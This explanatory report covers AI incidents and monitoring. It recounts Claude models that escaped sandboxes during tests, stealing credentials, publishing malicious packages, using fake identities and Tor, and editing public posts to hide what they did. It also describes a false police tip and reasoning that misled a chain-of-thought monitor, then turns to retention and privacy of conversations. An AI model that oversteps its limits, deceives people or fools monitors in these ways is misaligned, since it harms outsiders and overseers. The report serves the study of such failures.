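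The third search covered 481 million transcripts from non-cybersecurity tests, training environments and subagents (helpers to which an agent hands part of its work). One run can presumably produce several subagent transcripts, so this total isn't comparable with the 141,006 runs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed.

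Anthropic had already found all four incidents before it began the wide search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search as necessary to find them. The wide search provided evidence that there weren't many more. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Claude misses an intrusion, and finding four known cases again is a small test of this, because a search that missed a third of such cases would still find all four about one time in five.

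### The open network

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | Route to the internet | Another problem in the set-up | What the model did |
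|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its test machine | The fictional target shared a name with a real company | Took credentials and user data; in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials it found during the task | The fictional company's instructions named a package that didn't exist | Published malicious software |
| Internal research model | Through the machines it was attacking | The target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into another organisation's systems |
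| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same route as the research model | The command for abandoning the task didn't work | Took over a machine and read one person's private information |

Mythos 5 had read that the fictional company's employees installed a certain package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No such package existed, so the model published a malicious one under that name. Registration required an email address, and at one point the model searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that an email provider required. It eventually found a free provider that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

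A simple check before the tests would have revealed the open network. For example, a program on the Opus 4.7 test machine could have tried to load a public website. In the research model's test, the check would also have had to run on the machines the model was meant to attack, because the model reached the internet through them. Mythos 5 needed credentials to reach the internet, so a check in its test might have had to try those too. Anthropic accordingly writes of validating "all internet access paths", not only the settings of the machine where the agent starts.

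An alarm on settings changes might not have helped. If the network was open from the start, there was no change to detect, just as PocketOS's access token had been too powerful since the company created it. The prompts also looked normal. Somebody would have had to check the claim that there was no internet access against the network itself.

Checks on the rest of the set-up could also have helped. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abandon the task. The command failed, and it tried to abandon the task seven more times. The research model looked for other targets after its own target shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit within four turns every time.

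But checking the settings couldn't have shown what the models would do with an open network. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, while the research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The settings also didn't record whose data Claude had taken, and Anthropic needed that to know whom to warn.

A live monitor would have had time to intervene. The seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881 and published its package around action 1,400. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company watched only some high-risk tests live and generally reviewed just a sample of transcripts afterwards.

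Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation, check that the task is solvable, and have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a false claim may lead the model to conclude that everything it reaches is part of the test.

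For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests also found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

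In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought, and Anthropic took this as what the model believed. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

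By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system from the tool results, but it rarely did so during the task.

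Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there, a method it calls resampling. Edits at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package gave stronger signs that the network was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was fake, that share should have fallen.

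When told explicitly in an added line that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started.

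The same method weakened the hopeful interpretation of the research model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, allowing up to ten actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but it may have backed off in the original run largely by luck.

Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that the company was real, but in 75% of its answers it also claimed to be authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always conceded that its actions weren't permitted. When the company's system carried a notice forbidding access, the share of continuations in which the model contacted the real site fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining contact was read-only. Evidence that the company was a long-established business made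 almost no difference.

These experiments are limited because the replays start partway through a run that has already gone wrong, other models graded most of the answers, and in longer replays Claude invented the tool results. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found weak hints of unspoken doubt, which the company considers inconclusive. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

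Mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the chain of thought after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's agents had openly described their covert message board and plans, so a monitor could largely rely on what they wrote. With Mythos 5, a monitor would have had to compare the model's account with the tool results and notice that they didn't match.

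Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The check used in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents, so hiding those explanations from a monitor isn't a complete solution either. Like OpenAI's claim about its own monitoring, these results come from a company testing its systems on incidents it had already studied.

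In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did better but were still willing to do so about 30% of the time. They took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

### The false police tip

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September,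 72 days later.

Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip on 9 October. The police said that their system had flagged the message as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports that they criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

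Anthropic's instructions for the test prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't rule out sending ordinary forms. A network check wouldn't have found a fault, because the test required access to live websites. A reviewer could have noticed the omission before the test, though it is much easier to see afterwards.

The transcript contained the whole message, so the delay happened because nobody had looked for this kind of harm. A search for hacking could easily miss a polite note in a web form. The wide search published on 9 September covered many non-cybersecurity tests, but the tip came to light only 19 days later. Either the search didn't include this transcript or it didn't bring the tip to Anthropic's attention. A rule that flagged every form sent to a government web address might also have missed it, because the police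 site, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, has a commercial address.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Detecting that evasion would require seeing the requests, because the tool's configuration record could have shown only that the limits were in place.

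Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four break-ins and says their real-world impact was minimal. Some involved websites run by US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified those agencies. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The UK institute's test

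In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during a test in which it had intentionally allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in simulated networks, and only two took unsanctioned actions. Bhushan also cited this test.

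| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. That rate can't be compared with the six break-ins in 141,006 runs, because those 141,006 runs covered many different tests and models, and Claude may never have gone online in most of them.

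Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the public page became a less reliable record than the agent's own transcript. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

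The network was set up as AISI intended, so comparing its settings with the plan would not have revealed a problem. But in a number of runs, a configuration error affecting the task prompts led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits. This may have encouraged the agent to exceed those limits, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or direct their internet access at outsiders.

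Network monitoring raised the first alarm. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, quickly found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The response was fast, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The alarm was part of AISI's general security monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the test, and it wouldn't have gone off if the agent had reached GitHub without Tor. A reviewer who read only one run could also have missed part of what happened, because an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

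AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but the same permission also let them write to a stranger under a false name. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

AISI's researchers also investigated why Mythos 5 behaved this way (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In their simulated replications of the test, the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour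 as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning says that it is in a simulation.

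## The privacy cost of keeping and reading conversations

Anthropic could search millions of old transcripts without intruding much on its customers, because the transcripts came from its own tests and training. To search past conversations for real misuse, a provider has to store what its customers typed, and it then can't fully control who else sees those records. For example, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their models. By 2025, the two sides were fighting over the conversations of ChatGPT users who had no part in the lawsuit.

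### How a copyright case reached ChatGPT users

In January 2025, the Times and other news organisations asked the court to make OpenAI keep all of ChatGPT's output. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would do so without an order. Wang's order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), therefore made OpenAI keep all output it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

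OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as customers of the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the models. The Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt. The order also did not affect business customers with "zero data retention", because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers.

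OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news outlets. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve the data it already held, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was storing some user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it. A user in Canada who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore couldn't assume that OpenAI had erased it.

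The news organisations also wanted to read conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs in July and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed instead that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

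Both judges accepted that conversations with no news content could still matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends on how people generally use ChatGPT. They also thought that the small sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting the plaintiffs' use of the logs protected users well enough. Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison of the demand to a case about secret wiretaps, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

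The sample is at most 0.2% of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, so any one conversation was unlikely to be in it. But removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. A colleague may easily recognise a person who describes a rare illness, a small employer and a divorce. OpenAI complied with the order, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying material irrelevant to the case. It also notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit.

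In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also accuse it of deleting ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A user might regard such deletion as a kept promise, but an opponent in court can see it as destruction of evidence. The court had still not ruled on the main question of fair use by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

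A newspaper wanted these chats for a copyright claim, which is not why OpenAI had stored them. A provider that keeps conversations to catch misuse can't promise that nobody will use them for anything else. The most reliable way to prevent other uses is not to keep the conversations, which is what protected customers with zero data retention.

### What the providers keep, and who may read it

| Service | What the provider keeps by default | What an approved customer can change |
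|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Nothing; the exemption is for businesses |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | Keep prompts and responses out of those logs |
| Anthropic's most capable models | Prompts and responses, for at least 30 days | Zero retention, for a limited time |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Stop storage for abuse monitoring |

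OpenAI can keep its abuse-monitoring logs past the usual period if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes similar exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. Anthropic can keep content it flags for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

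Software does most of the reading. Anthropic's automated systems assess the stored text, and approved employees can read flagged content through a process that logs their access. Microsoft also lets its staff analyse prompts and responses for harmful content and patterns of abuse. Every false alarm that reaches a human reviewer may expose a harmless conversation, but Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate without human review.

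Customers can't always find out the current rules. A user on the forum Microsoft Q&A (2025) noticed that the 30-day limit no longer appeared in Microsoft's documentation. A reply said the limit still applied, but a bank that has to tell its regulator where its data goes can't rely much on a forum reply.

### What remains under zero data retention

OpenAI offers approved API customers two ways to keep their prompts and responses out of its abuse logs, Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention. Zero data retention also overrides requests to store an answer for later use. Neither covers every feature. For example, OpenAI's conversations service keeps messages until the customer deletes them, even under zero data retention, and files uploaded for later use also stay on OpenAI's servers.

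A provider can monitor customers even if it doesn't store their text. Its classifiers check each request as it passes through, and the provider keeps request metadata, account details and billing records. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps uploaded images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, so that a person can review them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

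These checks are weakest against misuse spread over many requests, as when spies using Claude divided up their attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, often sees such risks with more capable models.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required even customers with zero data retention to let it keep their conversations for 30 days if they use its most capable models. In a risk report, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the rule, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests.

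Some patterns can be detected without stored text, however. Anthropic also wants the history so it can catch people who reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A provider could detect many of these attempts by counting blocked requests per account, without keeping any prompts. The count would miss attacks divided into harmless-looking requests, and attempts spread over many accounts.

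Anthropic has since softened its rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention, while Anthropic's classifiers and other enforcement systems still check their traffic. These customers are then supposed to move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30 days of data but lets them store it in their own cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that customers can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. They pay their cloud provider for the storage.

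OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores its own conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Software then compares related conversations and looks for signs of misuse. If it finds any, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but no text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversations with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a suspension.

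That arrangement suits an honest customer with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the customer has every reason to investigate. It works less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI would then have a label such as "cyberattack, high severity", but the customer under suspicion would hold all the evidence. A dishonest customer might also try to tamper with the stored conversations before the software reads them.

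The DeepLearning.AI analysis also points out that hiding conversations from a provider's employees doesn't hide them from its systems. To scan a conversation, the provider's software has to decrypt and read it somewhere. When the analysis appeared, neither company had explained how this would work, published an independent audit, or addressed whether someone suing the provider could demand logs held on a customer's servers. OpenAI has since produced a technical paper on its system.

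OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular models after notifying a customer in writing. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let employees read it. A company with zero data retention therefore relies partly on OpenAI's judgement of which risks are severe.

### How Clio groups conversations

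Another way to reduce human reading is to show analysts only what large groups of conversations have in common. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. It also notes features such as the language.
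2. Another program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description for the whole group, again without private details.
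5. A model checks the descriptions for private information and removes any that fail. Clio arranges the rest into broader categories for analysts to browse.

Suppose 3,000 people ask for help writing letters to dispute a parking fine. An analyst would see a heading such as "Write appeals against parking fines" and the size of the group, but not details such as where anyone had parked.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It recovered the correct topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also used a model to grade how much private information remained after each step, and found little after the last one. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, though, and a model that misses a private detail when writing a summary may miss it again when grading one.

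Clio has found misuse that a monitor reading single conversations would miss. In one case, a network of accounts used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The network broke Anthropic's rules even though no individual conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also helped find false alarms, such as those existing classifiers raised over combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

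Anthropic had to trace the spam network to particular accounts to ban it, so the anonymity of the headings doesn't extend to everyone in a suspicious group. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't act automatically on Clio's results. It also excluded some accounts from the analysis, including those of organisations with zero data retention.

The rule against small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare misuse. One person planning a murder wouldn't form a group of their own, and might disappear into a large group of people writing crime fiction. The protection is also incomplete. Someone who knew a little about a victim could open many accounts and send similar conversations, hoping the victim's conversation would be grouped with theirs and influence the group's description. Clio doesn't mathematically limit how much one person's conversation can affect the result. Researchers at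 Google later proposed a system called Urania that does, using differential privacy, a method that adds carefully measured random noise.

### Services that can't read prompts

Some companies try to make it technically impossible for their own staff to read prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone asks a server for cryptographic proof of the software it is running, a step called remote attestation. It checks the proof against a public list of software versions and encrypts the request so that only approved servers can open it. The server answers and then deletes the data. Apple left out general-purpose logging and remote access for administrators, so only measurements that Apple defined in advance can leave the machine. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address.

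Such a design removes much of the usual evidence. Apple can count requests and limit how many a device may send, but it has no invocation log to search and has deliberately removed most of the request metadata that could link requests. It would be very difficult to compare accounts in the way that exposed the copying of Claude. Outsiders can check the list of software versions, which is a control-plane record. If a company secretly installed software that copied prompts, phones should refuse to send requests to the servers running it.

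A provider can still place a classifier inside the sealed server and let it block a harmful request or release only a verdict. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on such infrastructure, argues that this kind of design can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An appeal is hard to judge if nobody at the provider can read the conversation, and each update to the classifier produces new software that outsiders have to trust or inspect.

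When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider sees their prompts. Strict monitoring of hosted services may therefore push some users, both harmless and harmful, towards local models.

### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest pressure to read and report conversations has come from a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human reviewers flagged it for violent content.

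In 2025, OpenAI considered reporting the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against it. Its rule was to refer a user to police if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and it judged that the account didn't meet that standard. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some had urged the company's leaders to alert police. OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting.

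Monitoring conversations had therefore worked, at least in June. A classifier flagged the account, people read the text, and OpenAI banned the account. But after police published the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI might have connected the two sooner by making better use of account records, without anyone reading more conversations.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The RCMP already knew of the attacker. Officers had visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once taken guns that they later returned to their owner. A report about violent conversations would have added to that history and might have led officers to act differently. OpenAI couldn't have known about the visits when it judged the risk, which is an argument for reporting cases that look uncertain from the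 text alone.

Later that February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users and no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

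Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company had failed to warn police and never delivered the reforms it promised. Victims' families have also sued.

New allegations concern what ChatGPT told the attacker. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises an article in the magazine Mother Jones, which alleges that ChatGPT explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones article, republished it in November (2026, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*).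 Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes further allegations from later that month.

The Canadian Press notes that the Mother Jones article doesn't describe its sources, and the allegations remain unproven. The federal government said they raise serious questions for OpenAI, and Follman was still waiting for the company's answers in late September (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the account is right, a monitor that accepted "this is for a story" would have missed the danger, and only more of the conversation would have shown how the attacker arrived at that excuse.

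Looser criteria also mean that providers will report more harmless people to police. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. As an invented example, suppose that one in 100,000 of them writes something comparably alarming in a given week, and that ten of those 10,000 people are planning an attack. If OpenAI reported them all, police would receive reports on 999 harmless people for each dangerous one. The harmless people would include novelists and people in distress, some of whom might stop confiding in anyone if an officer came to the door. A provider can reduce that harm by having trained people review each case before reporting it, but then more employees would read more private conversations.

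### What configuration records reveal

Control-plane records intrude much less on customers' privacy than stored conversations do. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes an audit log that covers API keys, invitations, users, projects, failed logins and changes to settings. These entries mostly expose what staff do, and their employer can usually justify recording changes to a live system.

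Companies can therefore keep these records for longer. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps audit logs, although it doesn't guarantee to keep them permanently, and zero data retention doesn't affect them. Once a customer turns the log on, the customer has to ask OpenAI's support staff to turn it off, so the log is harder for a thief to disable than the prompt logging on Amazon Bedrock, which some thieves delete.

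Control-plane records can still expose private information. Years of entries can show when an employee works, how often they make mistakes and which colleagues they deal with. The records can also reveal business plans. For example, someone who saw a project called "merger-review" with five newly invited lawyers might guess that a merger was planned, without reading a single prompt. Some control-plane records also contain text. A history of edits to a system prompt may include details of unannounced products, internal rules or a password that an engineer carelessly pasted in. A court could presumably demand this history too, so a company should remove secrets before storing it and restrict who can access it.

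### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can borrow money. It doesn't require every chatbot provider to store conversations. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help people monitor how the system operates. A company will probably need records from both planes to do this, because modifications are changes in configuration and many risks appear only in use.

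The Act mostly does not specify what the logs must contain. But for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, they must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers of high-risk systems, and organisations that use them, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. An employer that screens applicants can't use the AI Act to justify keeping every applicant's answers indefinitely. Large model providers usually keep API conversations for only 30 days, so a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model will generally need its own logs.

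These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
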